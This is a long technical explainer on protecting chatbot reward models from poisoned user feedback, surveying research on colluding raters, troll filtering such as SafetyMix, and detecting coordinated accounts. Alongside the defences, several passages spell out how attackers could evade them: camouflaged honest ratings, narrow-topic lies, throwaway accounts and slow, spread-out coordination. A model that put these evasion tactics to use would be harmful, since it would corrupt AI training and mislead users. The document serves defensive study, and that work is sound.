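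The error comes from multiplying the three votes together as if each person had judged the reply separately. All three followed one decision, so the second and third votes add no information. Estimating their accuracy more carefully wouldn't help, because 0.9 may be correct for a group that tells the truth on nine items out of ten. When the model counts the three votes as a single source, the honest users' label prevails, but the developer first has to find out that the accounts belong together.

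Collusion also distorts the accuracy estimates. Suppose the same five people rate 100 items, and the three colluders always give the same answer, which is correct on 90 items and false on 10. They are as accurate as the honest users, but because they are three of the five voters, they agree with the majority on every item in the first pass. The honest users agree with it only about 82% of the time, because they make independent mistakes and usually answer correctly when the colluders lie. The model therefore gives the colluders more weight than the honest users in the next pass, and further passes don't correct this.

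A trusted set protects against camouflage only if it includes the kind of items the attackers lie about. If a group lies about 2% of items, 20 randomly chosen trusted items have roughly a 67% chance of including none of them. The developer should therefore choose trusted items from the topics that most need protection. The developer can also let a user's estimated accuracy vary with the item, as Subramanian and colleagues did, so that someone can be rated reliable about recipes and unreliable about a town's water. This requires more labels from each user, and attackers may have given very few labels on the topic they care about.

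### When colluders supply half the labels

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared the effects of careless and colluding workers on four real datasets. They added enough simulated workers to supply half of all the labels. The careless workers each answered at random. For each item, the colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label.

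Dawid and Skene's method handled the careless workers well, as did GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. Colluders made both methods, and majority voting, much less accurate on every dataset. Since the colluders picked their shared label at random, they would often have been right by chance. A group that deliberately chose false answers could reduce accuracy further.

Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to workers who rate a lot. They estimated the probability that each worker would label each item and divided the worker's vote by it. A worker who rates everything has a weight of 1, while a worker with a one-in-ten chance of rating an item has a weight of 10. The weighting improved all three methods when colluders were present.

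But the simulated colluders labelled every item, which made them the most active workers. Attackers who rated only the target slice could look like occasional users and receive extra weight. Even without attackers, the correction helps only if frequent raters are less accurate than occasional ones. That was true in two of the four datasets, and a developer usually can't check it without knowing the correct answers.

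### Separating colluders by their pattern of agreement

Two honest users who are each right 90% of the time should agree on about 82% of items with two possible answers, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two accounts with the same accuracy agree on every item, they are probably not judging independently.

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) extended this idea to groups. They assume that honest users err independently and do better than chance. Attackers may coordinate and answer however they like, but they can't see the honest users' answers. The method also requires more than K² honest users for K labels, which means at least five for a choice between safe and unsafe.

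Their method first builds a table of how often each pair of users agrees. An honest user's agreement with everyone else follows a fairly simple pattern because it depends on that user's confusion matrix and on how common each class is. Ignoring each user's agreement with themselves, the columns for honest users have a rank of at most K². An algorithm then removes irregularities from the table and sorts the users into two clusters, one of which should fit this pattern.

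The developer then has to decide which cluster is honest, either by assuming that the larger one is or by choosing the one that contains a user known to be honest. The method combines the labels from the other cluster into a single answer for each item and counts that answer as one more vote. In the five-user example, the honest users would then win the vote.

Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 users labelling 5,000 items with three possible labels. The attackers all gave the same wrong label to half the items and the correct label to the rest. As the proportion of attackers grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method quickly fell to 50%. The new method did better than the alternatives for most proportions of attackers when it was given one user known to be honest. Tests on six real datasets with simulated attackers showed similar trends, although accuracy dipped on some datasets when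 only 10% of users were attackers.

The method can fail when attackers corrupt few items. In one simulation, 30% of users were attackers who imitated ordinary human errors on the items they weren't attacking. When they corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm put everyone in the same cluster and detected no attack.

Occasional coordination between two attackers is hard to detect from how often they agree. If they behave like independent, 90% accurate users on 98% of items and coordinate on the other 2%, their agreement rises from 82% to 82.36%. They would have to rate about 45,000 of the same items before this difference stood out clearly from chance. Comparing many accounts at once would help, but few groups of chatbot users will ever rate enough of the same replies.

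### Penalising users for disputed labels

Jagabathula and colleagues tried to detect attackers without assuming anything about how they behave. Their methods apply to questions with two answers and assume that most users are honest. The methods use only items on which users disagree.

In the "soft" version, each user who answers a disputed item receives a penalty of 1 divided by the number of users who gave the same answer, and a user's score is the average of these penalties. In the five-user example, the colluders receive 1/3 each and the honest users 1/2, so removing the users with the highest penalties removes the honest ones. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that this happens whenever colluders outnumber honest users on each item, even if most users overall are honest.

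The soft version is better suited to attackers who always give the same answer. If q is the share of users who are honest and µ is their average accuracy, honest users can expect lower penalties only if

q × µ > 1/2.

If average accuracy is 80%, more than 62.5% of users have to be honest. The required majority is even larger if the attackers' favourite answer is usually correct.

The "hard" version is meant to catch colluders. For each disputed item, it gives one person on each side a full penalty of 1, choosing them so that penalties are spread among users as evenly as possible. A user's score is the sum of their penalties. Suppose three colluders lie together on 30 items, each of which also has two honest raters. No honest user rates more than one of these items, and there are no other disputes. The soft version gives the colluders a score of 1/3 and the honest users 1/2. The hard version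 divides 30 penalties among the three colluders, so each receives 10, while no honest user receives more than 1.

This defence depends on the same accounts lying repeatedly. If 300 accounts attack a single item, only one of them receives a penalty. The hard version can also punish honest users who rate many disputed items, because it doesn't adjust the total for how many items they rate.

In tests on five real datasets, using these methods to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of six ways of combining labels by an average of 9.8%. Those workers were unusual but not necessarily malicious. Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that if a developer doesn't know who the users are, a group of attackers can imitate an equally large group of honest users so well that, for some items, no method of combining labels does better than guessing. This holds even if all the honest users are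 perfectly accurate.

### Finding an honest minority

A developer with a few trusted judgements can in theory recover good labels even if most users are malicious. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume that a known fraction α of raters is reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and roughly agree with the developer about which items are better. The other raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The developer assigns items to raters at random and judges a few of the items personally.

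Since reliable raters agree with one another, their ratings should form one large group. If 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two separate groups of that size. The developer can use their own judgements to tell which group is reliable. Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm uses the overall pattern of ratings to estimate which items each rater would put near the top. It then averages the estimates for the raters who best match the developer's judgements.

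The developer's judgements are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Attackers could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but apply it to the items in a different order. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and the developer couldn't tell from the ratings alone which was honest.

If β is the share of items the developer wants to keep and ε is the acceptable loss of average quality, then, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the guarantee requires

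1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each rater and 1 / (β ε²) from the developer.

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the developer doesn't grow as more raters join, provided that the number of items grows no faster than the number of raters. But with β = 0.5, α = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 312,500 ratings per rater and 200 from the developer. These aren't literal requirements, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that their figure for raters could probably be lower. Still, the result is more useful as evidence that the problem can be solved than as a design for a rating system.

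Chatbot users also break the random-assignment rule, because they choose which replies to rate. Paid annotators could follow the rule, but even then the guarantee covers only average quality, not the quality of replies on each topic. In a set of 100,000 replies, an acceptable loss of 0.05 allows 5,000 completely bad ones, which could include every reply about one town's water.

### Trusted checks when most raters are biased

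Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler way to use trusted judgements, in which a learning program checks its raters as it goes along. All raters start with equal weight. Occasionally the program compares their ratings with a trusted check, then updates each rater's weight w:

w ← w × exp(−η |y − z|),

where y is the person's rating, z is the result of the check, and η controls how quickly trust changes. The program learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

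Suppose 80% of raters are biased and miss every check by 1, the honest raters match every check exactly, and η is 0.5. After three checks, the biased raters have slightly less than half the total weight, and after ten they have under 3%.

In the experiments, simulated raters judged simple programs rather than a chatbot. One program chose repeatedly among ten options. Dawid and Skene's method worked well when 20% of raters were biased but failed when most were. The method with trusted checks still learned the right choice when 80% were biased. It also taught a simulated robot to hop when 80% of raters rewarded standing still.

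The checks need to be accurate. Ghasemi and Crowley proved that attackers lose influence if their average bias exceeds 2σ, where σ is the typical error of a check. Attackers with a smaller bias can keep their influence, and noisier checks raise this threshold. The result also assumes that the checks measure what the attackers are lying about.

In another experiment, a program moved around a grid containing a goal, lava and worthless "candy". Biased raters praised the candy and played down the danger of the lava. The trusted check covered only the lava, but it exposed these raters because they lied about both. A group using camouflage could rate the lava honestly, pass every check, and keep its full influence over the candy ratings.

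## Filtering by user history when each reply has one rater

Most replies in a private chat have only one rater, the person who asked for them, so the developer can't compare users' ratings of the same reply. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) explains that Dawid and Skene's method fails in this case because a single vote is always the majority, so the method rates every user as perfect.

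When a reply has no second rater, the developer can compare the user's label with the prediction of a model trained on labels from other conversations. A single mismatch is weak evidence against the user, because the model is often wrong, but repeated mismatches are stronger evidence.

Nearly all the evidence for this approach comes from simulated users. The main exceptions are two tests on data from BlenderBot 3's users.

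### Why a model trained on bad labels can still expose them

The method can work if the errors are scattered, even though the model used to check the users was trained on their labels. Random mistakes follow no general pattern, so the model mostly learns the pattern in the correct labels, and its predictions then differ from the wrong ones.

Khetan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, with 100 simulated workers. In the main version, each worker either was always right or answered at random. The procedure has three steps:

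1. Train a model on the labels as they stand.
2. Compare its predictions with each worker's labels to estimate that worker's confusion matrix.
3. Train the model again, giving each label only as much weight as the worker's record supports.

Step 3 uses Dawid and Skene's formula with a single label for each item. If there are two equally common classes, a label from someone who is right 80% of the time counts 0.8 towards the answer they gave and 0.2 towards the other. If they answer at random, the label counts 0.5 towards each, so the model learns nothing from it.

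Two rounds were enough to improve substantially on the older methods. Khetan and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of labels, labeling many pictures once worked better than labeling fewer pictures several times. Their theory guarantees this when workers are at least 82.5% accurate, but in the experiments it held even when only about a fifth of the workers were reliable. On real annotations from paid workers, the method beat Dawid and Skene's clearly when each picture had few labels, but only slightly when each had nine.

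These results are encouraging for chatbot developers, who usually have many replies with one rating each. However, when each picture had one label, each simulated worker labelled about 500 pictures, far more than the number of replies most people will rate on a chatbot. The bad workers also guessed, whereas deliberate lies can follow a pattern that a model learns as easily as the truth.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

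Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta tested the approach against hostile users in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, measures how well a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the people labelling them try to mislead it.

The messages come from an existing set of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. Half are ordinary, and half are adversarial, meaning the crowdworkers were asked to make them difficult. About 10% of the messages are unsafe. Ju and colleagues simulated users by giving each one a selection of messages and then altering the labels. They call the honest users helpers and the rest trolls.

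| Simulated user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | A set percentage flipped |
| Master troll | Adversarial | A set percentage flipped |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | A set percentage random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and adversarial | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and adversarial | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial and all unsafe | Always "safe" |

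The lazy troll is careless rather than malicious. The other five produce labels that could come from someone trying to damage the classifier, though a bored user who always presses the same button would look just like a safe or unsafe troll.

The training set contained 200 messages, about ten from each user, so there were roughly twenty users, half of them trolls. Each user supplied about a twentieth of the data.

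### Four ways to filter

All the filters start with cross-validation. The developer splits the labelled messages into three parts, trains a model on two of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the third. The developer repeats this for each part, so every message's label is predicted by a model that wasn't trained on that message.

Removal by example deletes a label when the prediction differs from it. This catches isolated errors as well as malicious labels, but it doesn't take into account who gave each label. A variant flips the suspect label instead of deleting it.

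In removal by user, the developer measures how often the predictions disagree with each person's labels. If the share of disagreements exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer deletes everything that person submitted, including any correct labels. The developer can also apply both rules, keeping a label only if the prediction agrees with it and the person who submitted it has not exceeded the threshold.

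The fourth filter, which Ju and colleagues call soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), combines the two kinds of evidence in one score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(rest of the user's data).

Here f(x) measures how strongly the model supports the label on message x, g summarises its support for the user's other labels, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The developer drops messages that score below a threshold.

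Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and g is a simple average. A message that scores 0.6 would pass on its own. If the user's other messages average 0.2, the combined score is 0.4 and the developer drops the message. If they average 0.9, the combined score is 0.75 and the developer keeps it.

The paper's formula and text are inconsistent about α, which matters to anyone implementing the filter. In the formula, α = 1 ignores the user's history and so gives the purely example-based filter, but the text says that α = 0 does. The slip may come from another version of the score, which Shuster and colleagues describe as the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. In that version, α = 0 does remove the history. Adding the scores also has a different effect from averaging them. If scores can't be negative, a user could pass a fixed threshold just by submitting enough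 messages.

Trolls also contaminate the validation set, the held-back data the developer uses to decide when to stop training. Ju and colleagues therefore clean the training labels first, train a model on what remains, and use that model to clean the validation set. They then train the final classifier on the two cleaned sets. They released the benchmark and the code.

### Results against ordinary trolls

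The table gives the classifier's error rate after training with each filter, based on Shuster and colleagues' summary of the results. "Bootstrapping", another example-based method, changes the training loss to make the model less sensitive to doubtful labels.

| Filter | Error with helpers only | Error with half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Flipping suspect labels | 6% | 23% |
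| Removal by example | 5% | 19% |
| Removal by user | 6% | 23% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% |
| Removal by user and by example | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% |

Applying both kinds of removal eliminated most of the damage. Even with perfect removal, the classifier's error was 8%, compared with 4% when everyone was honest, presumably because removal also halved the training data.

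Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but on its own, removing suspect users worked less well than removing suspect labels. One likely reason is that each honest user removed by mistake takes about ten correct labels out of a training set of 200, and each troll the filter misses leaves all their false labels in. User history helped most when the developer also checked individual labels.

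In the helpers-only column, where nobody is attacking, removing users raised the error from 4% to 6%, while the soft score left it unchanged. A developer who expects few attacks might therefore prefer the soft score, even though the combined filter performed better when half the users were trolls.

A real service would also lose good corrections from users who know more than the model. Removing individual examples discards these corrections one at a time, but removing users may also discard everything else they have said. SafetyMix can't measure this loss because its helpers judged only ordinary messages in a task that required no specialist knowledge.

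### Trolls who pass the filter

Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and they mark all of them safe. Without a filter, they raised the classifier's error to 21%. Ju and colleagues report that user-based filters increased the error further, to between 28% and 38%.

A checking model that hasn't learned to recognise a subtle insult tends to predict "safe", which matches the troll's label. After ten matches, the troll has an excellent record. The false labels also make the model more likely to predict "safe" in general, so its predictions may conflict with the labels of helpers who correctly mark a message as unsafe. The filter can then delete some of the labels that would have corrected the error.

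One of the paper's figures doesn't fit this explanation. Against gaslight trolls, removal by user had a precision of 100% and a recall of 63%. On the usual reading, it removed 63% of the trolls' labels and no honest ones. That should have lowered the error, but this filter produced the worst result, an error of 38%, and Ju and colleagues don't explain why. Poor cleaning of the validation set might be responsible, since it could have stopped training at the wrong point.

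Gaslight trolls are also the most realistic attackers in the benchmark for someone protecting a chatbot from false claims. The group in the drinking-water example would upvote a plausible reply saying that the water is unsafe, rather than obvious nonsense, and a model with no independent information about the town would have little basis for rejecting it. Liu and colleagues found users praising unsafe replies in real conversations, and training on that praise would have a similar effect, whatever the users intended.

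### Two tests on BlenderBot 3's users

Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on 527 labelled utterances from BlenderBot 3's deployment, and the user-based methods again detected trolls better. The sample is small, and its users were probably unusually friendly. The paper appeared on 5 August 2022, the day the chatbot launched publicly, so the conversations must predate the more hostile visitors drawn by the launch publicity.

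Xu and colleagues later reused the method on a much larger scale to clean user ratings for their reward model. They cross-validated the ratings, calculated how often each user disagreed with the model, and deleted all ratings from users whose disagreement rate was above a threshold. They compared reward models trained on different data. The first results column gives accuracy on BlenderBot 3 replies, and the second gives accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones on a separate test set.

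| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, suspect users removed | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering removed about one error in fifteen. Xu and colleagues set aside 8% of the crowdworkers' judgements for testing, which would be at most about 1,800 replies, so the 1.3-point improvement amounts to roughly two dozen replies. They tested only on replies about which all three crowdworkers agreed, which left out the hardest cases.

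Paid annotation made a much larger difference. In a separate comparison on validation data, about 1,900 ratings from crowdworkers gave an accuracy of 82.5% on their own. A developer with a fairly small annotation budget could therefore match the accuracy that thousands of users' filtered ratings gave. Adding users' ratings to the paid ones raised accuracy to 83.8%, but this benefit almost disappeared as the number of paid ratings grew.

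A reward model trained only on crowdworkers' ratings got 90.4% of the safety test right. Adding users' filtered ratings reduced this to 87.6%. Xu and colleagues then raised it to 98.2% by adding existing safety datasets.

This is the best real-world evidence for filtering by user history, but it doesn't show how well the filter stops an attack. Nobody knows how many of the removed users were malicious, and many may have been careless or had unusual tastes. The test measured average accuracy, which a false claim on one narrow topic would hardly change.

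Meta didn't always filter users' ratings this way in its later work. When Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions users gave Meta AI's replies, they avoided major filtering, partly because it could introduce unexpected biases.

### Later methods for comparisons

Chatbots sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to judge the user without examining the text of the replies. They point out that developers can't easily test users with questions whose answers are known, because users write their own prompts.

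Their solution is to generate the two replies with different models, one of them stronger. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time. If μ is the rate at which careful people prefer the stronger model, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η (μ − 1/2).

A user with η = 1 chooses as carefully as the general population would, and a user with η = 0 chooses at random. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's estimates each user's η from their past choices, and the developer trains only on comparisons from users above a threshold. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved preference tuning in their experiments.

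The developer needs an outside estimate of μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model. A fully attentive user chooses it 60% of the time if μ is 0.6, and so does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 if μ is 1, so the choices alone can't distinguish the two cases. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to measure μ. The calculation also requires a fairly long history. If μ is 0.7, attentive users choose the stronger model 20 percentage points more often than careless users, and that gap reaches two standard errors after about 25 choices.

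The method models carelessness, not malice, since η can't fall below zero. Someone who chose the worse reply every time would still receive a low score, and the filter would remove them. But an attacker could choose the better reply on every ordinary question and lie only about the target slice. The filter would then rate them as attentive and keep their false labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes back to judging individual labels. It gives each comparison i a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the label that the developer observed as

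1/2 + (w − 1/2) m,

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the chatbot's current preferences agree with the label. A weight of 1 treats the label as genuine, a weight of 1/2 ignores it, and a weight of 0 treats it as the reverse of the truth. If m is −0.8, for instance, the model gives the observed label a probability of only 10% when w is 1, but 90% when w is 0.

If the weight on each comparison were unconstrained, training could discount any label the model didn't fit. The method therefore penalises departures from full reliability and requires most comparisons to be reliable. It doesn't need user identities, which could suit a company that separates feedback from accounts for privacy. Without identities, though, it can't use a user's history, and a group that supplies most of the comparisons on one topic could make the honest ones look like exceptions.

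### Short histories and camouflage

SafetyMix gives each user about ten messages. Real histories may be much shorter. In the BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analysed, conversations with at least one rating averaged about 2.5 ratings, although some people returned for more conversations.

To calculate the effect of a short history in a simplified case, suppose the checking model is right 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of the reward model trained on users' ratings, and its errors are independent. Suppose also that the developer removes any user whose labels disagree with more than half of the model's predictions.

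| User | Labels given | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 0.6% |
| Always lies | 10 | 97% |
| Nine honest labels and one lie | 10 | 1.6% |
| Always honest | 2 | 4% |
| Always lies | 2 | 64% |

When each user has given ten labels, the filter separates consistent liars from honest users almost perfectly, but with only two labels per user it misses more than a third of the liars. An attacker can therefore avoid building up a bad record by opening new accounts and giving one or two ratings from each. Ju and colleagues didn't test new accounts.

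Behaviour other than rating might identify some malicious users sooner. *Beyond Content* (2026) trained classifiers that easily separated troll accounts in influence campaigns from ordinary users of an online forum after very few actions. Trolls often began by starting several new threads in quick succession, while ordinary users more often replied to existing ones. Chatbots have no forum threads, so a developer would have to find equivalent signs, such as a new account that immediately asks about one obscure subject and rates every reply about it. However, an honest person with one urgent question could look similar.

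Removal by user is even less effective against camouflage. In the table, someone who gives nine honest labels and one lie is hardly more likely to be removed than someone who never lies. Removal by example would catch that lie 80% of the time, but it would also delete a fifth of all honest labels.

The soft score can make camouflage more effective. Suppose the model gives a false label a score of only 0.2, below the passing threshold of 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the combined score is 0.55 and the false label passes. The combined filter prevents this for false labels the model can detect, because it also requires each label to pass a minimum score of its own. SafetyMix doesn't include attackers who lie only on one subject, so there is no measurement of how much difference this requirement would make.

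### Groups and repeated training

Ju and colleagues also didn't test coordination. Their trolls mislabel messages independently, whereas a coordinated group repeats the same false label many times, and the checking model can learn it.

In the drinking-water example, 300 members of the group each upvote a reply that calls the town's water unsafe, and 200 honest users each downvote one. Suppose the developer splits these ratings into three parts at random and checks each part with a model trained on the other two. Each model trains on about 200 of the group's ratings and 133 honest ones, so it will probably learn that these replies are good. Its predictions then match the group's ratings in the part it checks and disagree with the honest ratings, which the filter deletes.

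Ju and colleagues describe splitting the data by message rather than by user, so one person's labels can help train the model that later checks that person's other labels. Keeping all of a user's labels in the same part would prevent this, but it wouldn't help against a group, because the other members would still supply the same lie. Training the checking model on paid annotators' labels would be safer, at least for topics that need protection. The model could still fail on claims the annotators hadn't covered, but it wouldn't be trained on the group's labels.

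Repeated training could make the problem worse. A chatbot service may filter each month's labels with a model trained on the labels it kept the month before. If the filter wrongly removes honest dissenters' labels in the first month, the next model will train on fewer of them and be more likely to disagree with those users again. Each false label that passes also improves the record of the account that submitted it. Ju and colleagues studied only one round of filtering and training, so the rate at which such errors would build up is unknown. A developer can limit these errors by checking every new filter against the same trusted set and by keeping the deleted labels so that a later model can reconsider them.

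## Finding accounts that act together

A filter that checks each account's history separately will usually miss 300 people who each give one false rating, because none of them has a bad record. Their accounts may still show a pattern when examined together, though each kind of pattern also has innocent explanations.

| Trace of coordination | What a chatbot's logs would show | Innocent explanation |
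|---|---|---|
| Burst in time | Hundreds of ratings on one subject within hours | A news story or a faulty update |
| Same rare targets | Otherwise unrelated accounts rate replies on the same few obscure subjects | People in one town or profession share interests |
| Near-identical prompts | Many accounts ask the same question in almost the same words | A class has the same homework |
| Shared device, network or payment card | Supposedly separate users have one of these in common | A family, school or employer shares it |
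| Accounts created together | Many raters signed up on the same day | The service had just been in the news |

Shared rare targets are often better evidence of coordination than shared popular ones. Suppose three popular subjects each draw ratings from one account in ten. If people choose subjects independently, about 1,000 accounts in a million will rate all three by chance. If each subject draws ratings from only one account in 10,000, the chance that a given account rates all three is one in a trillion, so even two such accounts deserve attention. But real interests are related, and someone who asks about a town's water may well ask about its council, so innocent overlap is more likely than this calculation suggests.

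The best evidence on finding coordinated accounts comes from real social networks, where the actions were Likes, follows and logins rather than ratings of chatbot replies.

### Turning ratings into a graph

A developer can represent the logs as a graph, with users on one side, items on the other, and a link wherever a user acted on an item. A coordinated group tends to form a dense block, in which many users are linked to many of the same items.

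On Facebook the items can be pages, but a chatbot usually writes each reply for one person, so the developer first has to group replies that make the same claim. Upvoting the claim that the town's water is unsafe should be a separate item from downvoting it. As with caps per topic, the developer has to make these groups broad enough to include reworded prompts but narrow enough to leave out unrelated ones.

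Each rating also needs a time and some account identifier, so the developer has to build the graph before any privacy measure removes them.

### CopyCatch

Facebook's CopyCatch searches for users who Like the same pages at around the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n users and m pages, where all the users Liked each page within a window of length 2Δt. Every page has its own window, so a group can't avoid detection by waiting months between pages. A looser version requires each user to match only a set fraction of the pages.

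An exact search would be too slow on billions of Likes, so the program starts from many randomly chosen Likes. It finds users who Liked the same page at about the same time and looks for other pages they Liked together. It then adjusts the pages and times over several rounds.

The rule limits how fast a group can act, however many accounts it has. If an attacker with N accounts promotes M pages one after another, using as many accounts as possible on each, the number of Likes they can add quickly without detection is

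(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1).

Facebook keeps its settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week. With those settings, 1,000 accounts promoting 100 pages could quickly add 5,824 Likes out of a possible 100,000. After that, most pages could gain fewer than 20 a week. A different arrangement of Likes might add more, but finding the best one is an unsolved mathematical problem.

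CopyCatch could miss an attack on a chatbot that targets fewer than m items. With m = 5, all 1,000 accounts can Like the same four pages at once without triggering the rule. Facebook's spammers had trouble controlling many accounts, so they reused the same ones on many pages, but a group that wants to plant one false claim about a town's water may need only one item. Lowering m to 1 would catch the group but would also flag everyone who reacts to the same news story.

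Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found that all of them were deceptive. Only five clusters came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen credentials or social engineering. So many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know how they were being used. Facebook removed some of the Likes these accounts had given in the past month and stopped them from Liking pages for the next month.

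### SynchroTrap

SynchroTrap, also used at Facebook, extends the idea to actions that a user can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, count two users' actions as a match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time, such as an hour. The object can be a target, such as a page, or something the attacker needs, such as an internet (IP) address. If two users performed a and b actions, and k of them match, their similarity is

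k / (a + b − k).

The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then treats each connected set as a cluster. It can compare accounts on one object at a time or on all objects together.

Accounts that act together can hide from a comparison of all their ratings by adding ordinary ones. If two accounts each rate ten replies and eight ratings match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If each adds 40 ratings that don't match, it falls to 8/92, or 0.09. Comparing ratings on only one topic excludes the extra ratings on other topics. But if each account rates that topic only once, any two accounts that do so within the same hour match perfectly, even if both users are honest.

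In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists checked random samples of the accounts and judged over 99% malicious. For each type of activity that other defences already covered, those defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap itself missed.

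Part of this accuracy came from ignoring small clusters. Facebook's team set a minimum cluster size of 200 accounts, and almost every account in clusters above that size proved malicious. The same minimum could be too high for a chatbot. In the drinking-water example, 101 accounts giving two ratings each could outvote all the honest ratings on the topic. A lower minimum would catch smaller malicious groups but also wrongly flag more families, classes and offices.

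Cao and colleagues think that attackers synchronise partly because they have few machines and their customers set deadlines. Volunteers who rate a chatbot from their own phones have neither constraint, so they could spread their ratings over months. A group trying to influence a particular training batch would have less time.

### FRAUDAR and camouflage

FRAUDAR searches for dense blocks without using time at all. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed it for fraudsters who also act on honest items to look normal. In its simplest form, the score of a set S of users and items is

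g(S) = links inside S / number of users and items in S.

The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the user or item with the fewest remaining links. It records the score at each step and returns the set with the highest score. Hooi and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the best possible one.

Suppose 300 accounts all upvote the same ten false claims. The block contains 3,000 links and 310 users and items, so its score is 3,000 divided by 310, or about 9.7. If each account also gives 50 honest ratings to recipes, the block's score doesn't change, because those links lead outside it. The method also works when attackers hijack real accounts with long and varied histories.

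FRAUDAR found a block of about 4,000 followers and 4,300 followed accounts in a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links. Within the block, 68% of all possible links were present. Most of the detected accounts had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services, while almost none of the accounts in two comparison groups had. Twitter had not caught the detected accounts in the seven years since the data was collected.

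That block had about 1,400 links for every account in it. A group attacking a chatbot could be much harder to detect. If 300 accounts each upvote one false claim, the group's score is 300/301, and adding more accounts can never raise it above 1. Two hundred honest residents who downvote the claim would get almost the same score.

Honest users can also form denser blocks than attackers. If 5,000 language students each rate the same 20 exercises, they score 19.9, about twice as much as the group with ten false claims. FRAUDAR allows each link to have its own weight, so a developer could reduce the weight of links to popular items. If the links to these exercises had a tenth of the weight, the students would score about 2.

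### SybilRank's dependence on friendships

SybilRank uses a different kind of evidence, the difficulty of getting real people to accept a fake account as a friend. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe how it spreads trust through a social network:

1. Divide a fixed amount of trust among accounts known to be honest.
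2. In each round, have every account pass its trust to its friends in equal shares.
3. Stop after a small number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and rank the accounts by the result.

Fake accounts with few real friends receive little trust, even if they have many links to one another. The process must stop early, because trust per friend would eventually become equal across all accounts and make the ranking useless.

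On Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's staff inspected accounts that users had reported, only about 5% were fake.

The assumption fails when fake accounts befriend many real users. *Íntegro* (2017) notes that attackers can do this with simple tricks, and presents a system that first predicts which users are likely to fall for these tricks. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti this system reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are really fake. A tenfold improvement is possible only where SybilRank's precision was about 10% or lower, far below the figures from its first deployment.

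Hijacked accounts are another problem, because they keep their owners' friends. When SynchroTrap's developers used SybilRank to rank the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught, some appeared in the middle or near the top of the list.

Chatbot users usually have no friendships through which trust could spread between accounts. Shared devices and payment cards mostly link accounts belonging to the same person, so they couldn't spread trust from one honest user to another. Ratings of the same claim would link strangers, but attackers could easily create those links by upvoting whatever honest users upvote. Invitations or shared workspaces might help, though only for some users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a later Facebook method that can detect new fake accounts after only a few friend requests, but it still needs those requests and people's responses to them.

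### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are colluding. A detector catches 95% of the colluders and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | 500 | 475 |
| Innocent users | 999,500 | about 5,000 |

Fewer than one in eleven of the users the detector flags are colluders. To raise that to nine in ten without missing more colluders, the detector could flag only about 53 innocent users, or one in 19,000.

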